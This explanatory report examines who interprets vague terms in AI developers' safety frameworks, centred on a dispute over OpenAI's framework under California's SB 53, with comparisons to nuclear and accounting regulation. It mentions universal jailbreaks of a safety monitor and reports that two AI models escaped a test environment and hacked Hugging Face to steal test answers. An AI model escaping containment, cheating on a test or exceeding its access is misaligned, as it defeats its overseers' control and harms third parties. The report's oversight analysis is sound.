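# Who decides what ambiguous terms in AI safety commitments mean

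## What leaves an AI safety commitment open to several readings, and who decides now?

An AI safety commitment is a company's promise about how it will handle severe dangers from the AI models it builds. The most detailed commitments appear in safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) sets out how it tests its models for dangerous abilities, which results call for extra precautions, and what those precautions are. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares such documents. The elements they share include conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for revising the framework.

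Developers began writing these documents voluntarily, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the legislature left the content of the frameworks to the companies.

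So the company writes the rule and a public official enforces it. If the rule contains a word like "sufficient", somebody has to decide what it means. Lawyers use the term "interpretive guidance" for an official or recognised statement that explains an existing term rather than making a new rule. Nuclear and accounting regulators issue a lot of it. For safety frameworks, the companies that wrote them have done most of the interpreting so far.

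### Words, conditions and measurements

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its second version, is a useful specimen, because people have since fought over what it commits the company to.

AI safety commitments are open to several readings partly because they use evaluative words. OpenAI promises not to deploy a highly capable model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it gives no number for "sufficiently," so a reader cannot work out whether a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such a disaster would be low enough.

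OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that writes software, shows how broadly the word "sufficiently" can be read. Expert testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests. They found six complete and 14 partial universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that work across a whole set of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, built another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimized, arguing that jailbreaks are hard to discover, that account monitoring would still catch the people who used them, and that it could respond quickly once one became public. That may well be right, since the monitor is one of several layers and the company's own testers worked on earlier versions of the model. But nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted this judgment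 from the word "sufficiently".

The conditions that trigger a safeguard can also be ambiguous. When a document mentions two capabilities in connection with one safeguard, it may not be clear whether either capability triggers the safeguard or only the two together. Testing can't settle this because the ambiguity is in the drafting.

Some terms have a definition but no agreed measurement. OpenAI describes "long-range autonomy" as, roughly, a model's ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack without a human directing it. The definition contains no figures, so it leaves open how long the series must be, which tasks count, and how often the model must succeed.

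### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. High means that a model removes bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that the model met this definition, but treated it as High as a precaution because it had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests and OpenAI could not rule High out.

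What follows from High is laid out in a table in the Preparedness Framework. One column describes the capability, the next describes the associated risk, and the last lists safeguards. The argument is about two entries in the cybersecurity row:

- The risk column has a paragraph on criminals scaling up their attacks, and then another that opens "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Its point is that a model able to get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk.
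- The safeguards column includes High-standard safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means a model working against its developers' intentions, say by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. Autonomy does not come up in this entry.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, based its reading on the safeguards column. It argued that because the model was classified as High and OpenAI did not appear to have the misalignment safeguards in place, the company had violated its framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and the company's reply that it was confident it had complied.

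OpenAI had already called its own wording "ambiguous" in a note in the system card. The note said the "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. In effect, it applies a phrase from the risk column to the safeguards column. OpenAI promised clearer wording in future versions.

The text gives that reading some support. The last column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI describes a selection process that starts from the plausible ways a risk could come about. If the misalignment risk arises only in autonomous models, a model without autonomy has no such risk to guard against. Other passages weigh against the reading. OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments it might use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, which suggests that it should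 demonstrate a lack of autonomy in a safeguards report rather than treat it as a reason not to write one. A separate table lists, as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High capability in any tracked area, but it is unclear whether that response assumes the model is autonomous. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checks activity after the fact, would not be adequate for such a report. On the text alone, the Midas Project's reading is probably stronger, but not so clearly that a court would have to agree.

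Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that proxies could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

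The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI took the model's results in simulated network attacks to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which the security firm Irregular used to test planning and execution of multi-stage attacks.

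The outcome depended on where OpenAI put the burden of proof. It treated the model as High for cyber capability because it could not rule High out. For autonomy, it judged the safeguards unnecessary because it did not yet have evidence of the capability. The framework does not explain why doubt should favor caution in the first case and count against it in the second. If OpenAI had treated doubt about autonomy as it treated doubt about cyber capability, the same test results would have required the safeguards.

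Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That complaint matters legally because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework but requires it to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. A company that describes a change as a clarification can put it in a system card and leave the framework as it was.

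The attorney general is the only official with the power to test OpenAI's reading. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### What happened next

OpenAI kept to its interpretation in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. It again found no evidence of the autonomy that would make internal deployment dangerous, citing TerminalBench and the limits staff noticed when using the model.

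Then in July two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased system, broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI plainly had a model with long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026) revisited the February dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* and reported no state action on it.

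The break-in also started a new argument over the meaning of "Critical", the level above High. At Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach Critical if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems and build working exploits for them. Johnston thought the models had reached Critical on a plain reading, but he granted that the exploits in the Hugging Face attack might not cover every severity level. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. This second criterion doesn't mention severity levels, so the argument would be over whether the attack was "novel" and the target "hardened". When asked whether the models met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer directly and said that a review was under way.

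In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI did warn in August that a different model, the upcoming Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run stayed on hold, while some work on Astra continued under tighter controls. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI again decided for itself whether "may meet" was enough to trigger the promised halt, and whether a partial pause counts as a halt.

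None of this breaks the framework's own procedure. OpenAI refers questions about which models are covered to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders. The group also assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside experts may advise. The developer's reading applies until an enforcer brings a case and a court disagrees.

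### Rewriting the promise

The developer can also change which text applies. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its declared framework under SB 53. The new document does not include the disputed requirement of misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. It uses terms such as "acceptable levels" and "appropriate" mitigations, and its top tier for cyber risk repeats the "all severity levels" wording almost exactly, so the July argument could recur over a document with legal force. OpenAI also writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. It is therefore also open to interpretation whether promises made only in the Preparedness Framework remain enforceable.

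The clearer wording promised in February was still unfinished in the autumn. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and in late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025), Coggins and colleagues tried to determine systematically how much the framework's text requires. They applied the notion of an affordance, which is what an object makes easy or hard for its users, to the policy document. Their method grades how strongly the text pushes its user towards an action, distinguishing text that demands the action from text that only requests or encourages it. They then compared the framework's coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of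 24 categories of AI risk.

By their count, the framework requests evaluation only of risks in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and gives no priority to 21 of the 24 risk categories. It does not require evaluation of any category. It also encourages deploying systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm.

The coverage figure is accurate as a description but weak as a criticism, because OpenAI chose to limit the framework to catastrophic harms. OpenAI dropped the "Medium" level in this version, but the complaint about it makes sense if it refers to everything below High, which can be released without the special safeguards. The strongest claim is that the framework requires nothing. OpenAI wrote that before deployment "every covered model undergoes" a suite of automated tests, and most readers would take that as a commitment. Grammatically, though, it describes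 what the company does, and OpenAI's own committee decides doubtful cases of coverage. So a careful attempt to measure what the text requires still depends on a contestable reading of it.

The legal framework of May 2026 added harmful manipulation, loss of control, and nuclear and radiological weapons to the risks covered, which already included biological and chemical weapons. It did much less to strengthen the obligations. OpenAI again describes its pre-deployment tests in the present tense, writes that it "may" consult outside experts, and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

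### Should the terms stay open?

There is a serious argument for leaving these terms open. The science is unsettled, and a definition fixed today could lock in a bad test. OpenAI has revised its cyber evaluations repeatedly. It introduced its simulated-network test in April 2025, rebuilt its set of hacking puzzles that July after some had become trivial, and added new scenarios in several later releases. A regulator who had tied "High" to the tests of April 2025 would have been using outdated tests by the following winter. It is also unclear what a better standard would look like. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, endorsed safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that other dangerous industries use, but called them an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings surprises. It described its guidelines for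 them as initial, and a strict reading of "sufficient" written in the spring would have come before even those.

Strict readings may also lead companies to promise less. If a company could be fined for breaking any specific commitment, its safest course is to use a vague word like "appropriate" instead.

The argument that the science is unsettled holds for terms like long-range autonomy, for which nobody yet has an adequate test. It does not apply to the central question in the February dispute, which was whether a safeguard depends on one capability or two. That is not a scientific question, and OpenAI settled it for itself in one sentence. Even where measurement is the real difficulty, an interpreter can leave the choice of test open and still decide which way doubt should count. It can also revise its guidance as methods improve, without a new statute. The worry that developers will make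 vaguer promises is harder to dismiss. An interpreter with power over the meaning of "sufficient" but not over what developers must put in their frameworks could end up with very little to interpret.

### What a reading can do, and how to judge whoever gives it

"Binding" needs an object. An interpretation can have any of these effects, and they do not always come together:

- It binds the developer, who must follow it even while disagreeing.
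- It binds the enforcer, so that an attorney general could not sue a company for conduct that the published reading allows.
- It binds the courts, and a judge must accept it even where she would have read the words differently.
- It only persuades. Everyone remains free to depart from it, although departing may be so costly or risky that few do, and then it is binding in practice.

An enforcer might bind itself to one reading, for example, and leave a court free to take another view. OpenAI's note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card belongs at the bottom of the list because the attorney general or a judge could reject it, and OpenAI itself could replace it in its next system card.

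Six tests help in comparing possible interpreters. The last column applies them to the present arrangement.

| Test | What it asks | The developer reading its own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Does a law give the reading force, and against whom? | No force against an enforcer or a court |
| Expertise | Can the interpreter judge the technical evidence? | Strong: it has the models, the test results and the staff |
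| Independence | Does the interpreter gain or lose by the answer? | Weak: the answer may decide whether its own product ships |
| Open procedure | Can outsiders see the question, comment on it and read the reasons? | Weak: in February, a note published with the release |
| Court review | Can a judge correct a wrong reading? | Under SB 53, once the attorney general sues |
| Speed | Does the answer come before the decision it should govern? | Immediate |

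The present arrangement persists largely because developers have strong expertise and can act quickly. If a public body had taken up the February question at once and needed six months to answer it, it would have published its reading in August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

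## How did nuclear regulators make "adequate protection" checkable?

US nuclear law depends on a phrase about as vague as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". Under section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nuclear plants must "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress left the definition of "adequate" to the Atomic Energy Commission and, from the mid-1970s, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors.

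The NRC made "adequate protection" checkable by writing layers of more specific text under the statute, rather than relying on a single definition, and by making operators show that they comply before they start a reactor. An operator today can usually find out what the phrase requires of a particular pump or calculation.

### From the statute to the plant

- **Statute.** "Adequate protection" binds the operators and the NRC itself.
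- **Regulations.** The NRC issues these after public comment, and they have the force of law. Some set fixed limits on temperature, pressure or radiation dose, and some adopt engineering codes from professional societies. The General Design Criteria cover the basic features of a plant. Under Criterion 28, for example, designers have had to analyze what happens if a control rod shoots out of the core or drops.
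- **Regulatory guides.** NRC staff describe a way of meeting a regulation that they would accept.
- **Staff review plans.** These are the instructions for the NRC reviewers who check an application. The NRC publishes them, so an applicant can see in advance how the staff will judge its work.
- **License.** This applies the rules to one plant and binds its operator. The safety analysis behind it describes the actual equipment and the accidents it must withstand.

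An inspector can check whether a plant has the equipment its safety analysis describes, even though she can't tell by looking whether the plant is "adequate".

The NRC interprets its regulations mostly through guides. When it issued one in 1998, it described the contents in *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* as "a method acceptable to the NRC staff". An applicant that follows the guide can expect the staff to accept its method. The word "a" means the applicant may also propose another method, but it then has to convince the staff that the alternative satisfies the regulation just as well. That takes time and money, so a guide can be binding in practice.

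The staff's view does not bind the five-member Commission that runs the agency. Under *§ 50.3 Interpretations* (10 CFR 50.3), only a written interpretation of the reactor regulations from the General Counsel, the agency's chief lawyer, binds the Commission, unless the Commission authorizes something else in writing. An operator that relies on an inspector's word, or even on a senior engineer's letter, has no guarantee that the Commission will agree.

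This provision formally creates an authority that AI safety frameworks lack: a named official whose reading the enforcer must accept. In practice, it has hardly mattered. In *The Sunset Rule* (2025), the NRC wrote that people had rarely used or relied on the provision, which dates to 1947, and that there was "considerable doubt" whether a subordinate officer could bind the Commission on a question of law. The agency set the provision to lapse on January 8, 2027, unless it grants an extension. Nuclear regulation evidently managed without a binding interpreter because the guides and license reviews settled most questions first.

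### What a court added

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued over how the NRC was deciding what "adequate" required in backfitting, which means ordering changes to a plant that already has a license. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that allowed most backfits only if they substantially increased safety and the benefits justified the costs. The rule exempted backfits needed to prevent "undue risk", the NRC's usual term for anything short of adequate protection, but not those based on a new interpretation of undue risk. Cost could therefore stop the NRC from raising the standard, though operators had to meet the existing one regardless of cost.

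In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit struck down the NRC's backfitting rule. The court agreed that adequate protection is "not a self-defining concept" and does not mean zero risk, and it left the Commission to decide which safety measures the standard requires. But the Commission must ignore costs both when it defines the standard and when it applies it to a plant. Once a plant is adequately safe, the NRC may require further improvements and weigh their costs. The court rejected the advocacy group's argument that costs could never count in backfitting.

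The judges called the 1985 rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose. One of them, Judge Williams, did not join the discussion of section 182(a) because he saw no disagreement between the parties about it. The NRC nonetheless wrote the court's distinction into a new rule in 1988. The group challenged that rule too, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, but the court upheld it.

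The court decided which reasons could count and left technical questions, such as how thick a pipe should be, to engineers. A judge could interpret "sufficiently minimize" in the same way. She would not need to know how to run a jailbreak test to rule on whether a developer may count a competitor's head start as a reason for weaker safeguards.

The 1988 rule's treatment of written commitments is also relevant to safety frameworks. In its backfitting guidelines, the NRC excludes costs both when it decides questions of adequate protection and when it enforces "written licensee commitments". If an operator has promised something in writing, the NRC can order it to keep the promise without first showing that the benefit is worth the expense.

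### A worked example

Some of the guides contain numbers. One is the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (RG 1.174), Revision 3, for operators who want to change something their license depends on and support the request with a risk calculation. This revision dates from January 2018 and was still the latest on the NRC's list of guides in April 2026.

The main quantity in the guide is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. Such accidents are too rare to measure their frequency by counting, so engineers calculate it with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would then have to fail, and multiply each event's frequency by the probability of those failures. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and its backup cooling would fail in one such case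 in 10,000, that sequence contributes 0.05 × 0.0001, or five in a million per year. Engineers add the contributions from all the sequences to get the plant's total.

Take an imaginary plant with a total of 30 in a million per year. The operator wants to test a backup pump less often. A hidden fault could then go unnoticed for longer, and the recalculated total is 34 in a million. The increase is four in a million, which the operator compares with the guide's acceptance regions:

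| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How NRC staff treat the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | They will consider it, without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | They will consider it if the plant's total is below about 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | They will not normally consider it |

The pump request falls in the middle row, and the plant's total is about a third of the ceiling, so the request can go forward. The same request would normally fail at a plant that started with a total of 120 in a million. A change that added 20 in a million at the first plant would also normally fail, even though the plant's total would still be only half the ceiling. The operator must also check a second measure, the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity, whose limits are ten times stricter.

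Passing these checks only gets the request considered. The staff also ask whether the plant keeps several independent layers of protection and enough margin for error, and those are matters of judgment. The staff don't treat the boundaries as sharp lines either.

A calculated frequency also depends on what the engineers include in the model. As of 2024, all 67 of the NRC's own risk models of operating US plants covered high winds and earthquakes, but only 23 included fire. Two honest analysts could therefore get different totals for the same plant. The staff have responded with more guidance. *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, a companion guide on risk models, refers readers to a separate document on how to handle uncertainty.

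The numbers don't define adequate protection either. They apply to changes at plants that the NRC already considers safe enough to run. The NRC chose to put the line at one in 100,000, and no calculation shows that it belongs there rather than at one in 50,000. But once the agency had published its choice, an outsider with the model could check which row a request belonged in.

### The overhaul since 2025

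In May 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance in Executive Order 14300. The work spans 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a September 2026 letter from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the agency (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). An executive order cannot amend a statute, so adequate protection remains the legal standard.

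The changes that the NRC had finalized by November 2026 mostly concern evidence and procedure. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reported in October that the first major change to the reactor regulations lets applicants rely on test data from government demonstration reactors. Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between their reactor and the demonstration reactor that could affect safety. In November the agency announced a rule that narrows the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

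The pending proposals would change the layers themselves more. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page draft from July 2026 that would let applicants propose alternatives to fixed numerical limits and justify departures from the General Design Criteria without a formal exemption. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) adds that operators could seek alternatives to more of the engineering codes. Regulations would then work more like guides, setting a default method and requiring anyone who prefers another to justify it.

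The same draft covers a vague phrase that operators apply themselves. They may make many changes to a running plant without NRC permission, provided each change causes no "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. The NRC would let them use core damage frequency to show that a change meets this condition. Operators now use figures like those in Regulatory Guide 1.174 to support requests to NRC staff. Under the draft, such figures would also help them decide whether they need permission.

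A companion proposal would replace a vague standard with defined thresholds. Operators currently have to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. NRC officials told reporters that this had led to open-ended, subjective expectations at very low doses. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the dose limits themselves would stay. Murray and Kaptur asked for the scientific basis and for the NRC's criteria for judging that the new requirements protect people as well as the old ones. A threshold is easier to check than "reasonably achievable", but it also removes the duty to do better once the operator is below it. Replacing "sufficient" with a number in an AI framework would involve the same trade-off.

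The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the rulemakings, listed planned publication dates of December 29 for the final licensing rule and December 31 for the radiation rule. gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the NRC has also proposed changing how it sets new requirements for existing plants, the subject of the 1987 case.

This complicates the NRC's record on independence. In the Sunset Rule, the NRC wrote that the President's direction left it no discretion over whether to issue the rule, although it kept its authority over individual regulations. Operators can't pressure the NRC as easily as a product team can pressure its own company's safety committee, but a president can set the NRC's agenda.

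### How much of this carries over to AI

Risk assessment for reactors works because plants use similar pumps and valves, which fail at rates that engineers can record. AI developers have little comparable data, and each new model may fail in different ways from the last. Pump failures are also not deliberate, whereas a criminal using an AI model looks for the weakest point in the system. Nobody knows, for instance, how to turn the jailbreaks that testers found for GPT-5.3-Codex into a yearly probability of catastrophe. Outsiders could not check the inputs to a table of acceptance regions for AI, however precise the table looked.

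The lack of data is less of an obstacle than it seems, though. The NRC issued the first version of Regulatory Guide 1.174 in July 1998, 44 years after the Atomic Energy Act. For most of that time, regulators gave "adequate protection" its meaning mainly through engineering requirements, such as installing a particular system or analyzing a particular accident. An AI regulator could write similar requirements now, such as requiring a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability to treat the model as having it. Such requirements could become outdated. The NRC is now rewriting rules that, after decades of use, fit one type of reactor badly, and AI methods change much faster than reactor designs.

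A bigger problem is that SB 53 doesn't require developers to get a license before releasing a model. The NRC's regulatory guides have force because operators need its approval, so doubt counts against the applicant. If California published a guide to "sufficient" safeguards, it could serve as a safe harbor for developers who followed it. But a developer could ignore the guide and release anyway, and the attorney general would still have the burden of proving that its safeguards fell short.

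Licensing is also slow. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that contested hearings on reactor applications often took years, and that under a new rule the NRC aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol within about six months.

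The NRC's way of handling changes at running plants may be the easier part to borrow. The operator makes the first decision, as AI developers do now, but it applies a test that the regulator wrote and records its reasons in writing for inspectors. Under such a system, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, but not decided for itself what the test was in a note published with the release.

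## How do accounting rule-makers and SEC staff settle disputed terms?

In accounting, too, the regulated company decides first. A public company prepares its own financial statements and judges whether an error is "material" or a loss is "probable", and an outside auditor then checks the result. The company doesn't get to define these words, because investors need them to mean roughly the same thing across companies. In the United States, a private board writes the standards slowly and in public. Government staff also publish their own views, much faster and without a public vote.

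### Who has the power

Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, the authority to set accounting rules for public companies. The SEC has left most of this work to the private sector. Since 1973 it has treated the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body with full-time members, as authoritative.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put this arrangement into law. Section 108 lets the SEC recognize a private body's standards as "generally accepted" if the body meets certain conditions. For instance, most of its trustees must have had no association with an accounting firm for two years, and it must have procedures for responding promptly to new accounting problems. The SEC (2003) found that FASB and its parent foundation qualified. Companies that file accounts with the SEC must therefore follow FASB's standards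 "unless the Commission directs otherwise".

FASB's standards bind companies but not the SEC, which kept its power to write accounting rules and has seldom needed to use it. In 2003 the SEC wrote that it had rarely refused a FASB standard and that it did not dictate the outcome of FASB's projects. It does expect to hear about board appointments in advance, and its staff send FASB questions that may need a new standard or a formal interpretation. The law requires public companies to fund FASB through an annual fee, which the SEC reviews, so a company that dislikes a standard can't punish FASB by withholding money.

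### Why companies follow bulletins that bind nobody

SEC staff have published their own readings in Staff Accounting Bulletins since 1975. The bulletins come from the Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews companies' filings, and the Office of the Chief Accountant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *GAO Legal Decision Regarding SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin 121* (Congressional Record, 2023) that the staff began publishing their views because large accounting firms had many chances to learn them in conversation and small firms had few.

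The bulletins carry a notice that they are not rules or interpretations of the Commission and do not have its official approval. Formally, they do not bind anyone, including the SEC's commissioners.

Companies follow the bulletins anyway because the staff who write them also read the filings. If a reviewer thinks a company has misapplied the rules, the staff can send comments, and the company may end up revising figures it has already published. It then has to tell investors that the earlier numbers were wrong, which is also awkward for the auditor who approved them. The staff can refer serious cases to the SEC's enforcement division. Bulletins are therefore binding in practice, and few companies want to contest them.

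California's attorney general could publish bulletins about safety frameworks now, but they would carry the same kind of weight as SEC staff bulletins only if his office also routinely read the developers' documents and asked questions about them.

### When is an error "material"?

Companies don't have to apply accounting standards to immaterial items. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. That definition is hard to apply under deadline, and by the 1990s many companies and auditors were treating errors below 5% as immaterial unless the circumstances were egregious. Some companies used this shortcut to make small deliberate adjustments that improved their reported earnings, which the SEC gave as the reason for issuing a bulletin on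 materiality.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999) describes a company whose errors had inflated its earnings by two cents a share, or 4%. Management and the auditor concluded that the errors were immaterial because they fell below 5%. The SEC staff disagreed. They did not object to using a percentage as an initial step, but said it could not replace an analysis of the circumstances.

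Suppose the company had really earned 50 cents a share and reported 52, and that analysts had expected 51. The two cents turned a disappointing result into a good one. The staff listed other circumstances in which a small error may be material:

- It turns a loss into a profit, or masks a change in the trend of earnings.
- It affects whether the company complies with a loan agreement or a regulatory requirement.
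- It increases managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus.
- It involves concealing an unlawful transaction.

Deliberate errors draw more suspicion than accidental ones. A manager who adjusts a figure on purpose presumably believes investors will care about it, so the adjustment is itself evidence of materiality.

The SEC's chief accountant said at the time that the bulletin contained nothing new. That seems right as a matter of law, since the staff relied on the Supreme Court's definition and on FASB, which had declined in 1980 to set a general numerical test because no formula could capture everything an experienced person would consider. But the bulletin removed a safe harbor that the industry had created for itself.

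SAB 99 doesn't bind judges, but they have used it. In *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities* (2000), a federal appeals court found it persuasive and revived a lawsuit that a lower court had dismissed because the alleged misstatements were too small a share of revenue to matter. The law firm Akin Gump advised that courts were likely to judge materiality on the facts of each case rather than by calculating percentages. Companies also benefit from this flexibility. Managers often argue that an error well above 5% is immaterial because earnings were unusually low that year, and SEC staff have generally deferred to them.

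An AI regulator could write similar guidance on "sufficient" safeguards or on the evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Like SAB 99, this guidance would allow a benchmark such as TerminalBench as a first step and then list the circumstances in which a low score isn't reassuring, for example when a model keeps producing new findings after tens of hours of work.

### The bulletin that went too far

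In March 2022 the staff tried to settle the newer question of how a company should account for cryptocurrency it safeguards for customers. In the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 121* (2022), or SAB 121, they argued that crypto carried unusual risks of theft and loss, and that nobody knew how courts would treat it in a bankruptcy. They therefore believed the company should record a liability equal to the crypto's market value, and a matching asset.

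*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 121*, by the accounting firm BDO, gives the example of a company safeguarding $300,000 of crypto, which records a $300,000 liability and an asset of the same amount. After a loss, the asset falls to $297,000 while the liability stays at $300,000, leaving the company $3,000 short. Even when nothing goes missing, the two entries make the company look bigger and more indebted. This is a particular problem for banks, because the capital they must hold depends partly on the size of their balance sheets.

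The staff published the bulletin on March 31, and it took effect on April 11 without a public comment period. They expected most companies that already filed accounts to comply in their first financial statements for a period ending after June 15. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, objected at once, Atwood (2022) reported in *Crypto should be recorded as liability and corresponding asset*. She questioned whether a staff bulletin was the right way to make such a change.

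Senator Cynthia Lummis asked the GAO whether the bulletin was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel new agency rules. The SEC replied that the bulletin was not even a statement by the agency, because it bound nobody and at most indicated what the staff would recommend. In October 2023 the GAO decided that it was a rule. It reasoned, in a passage reprinted in the Congressional Record, that staff can speak for an agency and that companies could be expected to change their accounts to suit the staff who review them.

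The GAO's decision left the bulletin in force but let Congress vote on it, because Congress treats the publication of such an opinion as if the agency had submitted the rule itself, as Brannon and Carey (2024) explain in *The Congressional Review Act*. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that December, "It's just a staff accounting bulletin," according to Ho, in *Gensler Defends SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin on Crypto*. In 2024 both houses passed a resolution of disapproval, *H.J. Res. 109* (2024). President Biden vetoed it, and Congress failed to override the veto, according to CryptoSlate's *SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 121*.

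The bulletin stayed in force despite opposition in Congress, but the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 122* (2025) rescinded it on January 30, 2025, ten days after President Trump took office. Companies then went back to using existing accounting standards to decide whether they had a liability.

The content of the two bulletins better explains why SAB 99 lasted and SAB 121 failed than their legal status does, because the GAO interprets "rule" so broadly that it would probably cover SAB 99 too. In SAB 99, the staff explained a word that courts and FASB had already defined, and left each company to apply it. In SAB 121, they prescribed a particular entry, at a particular value, by a particular date, which few companies would have worked out from the existing standards.

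The same limit would apply to an AI regulator. It could safely explain what a developer should consider before calling its safeguards sufficient. But if it announced that "sufficient" now means passing a named test by June, developers could reasonably call that a new rule.

### How FASB gets from a question to an answer

When FASB takes up a question, its staff research the problem, the board discusses it, and FASB publishes a full proposed text, called an exposure draft, for public comment. Companies, auditors, investors and academics respond, and the board then reconsiders the draft, often changing it. According to minutes from FASB (2007), every conclusion is tentative until the members vote in a formal written ballot. The result may be a new standard or an interpretation, which explains an existing standard.

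FASB can send questions that need a faster answer to its Emerging Issues Task Force. In 2003 the task force had about 13 part-time members, mostly unpaid, from accounting firms, companies, investment analysis and universities. This lets practitioners contribute their knowledge quickly, but FASB must ratify any consensus they reach before companies can rely on it.

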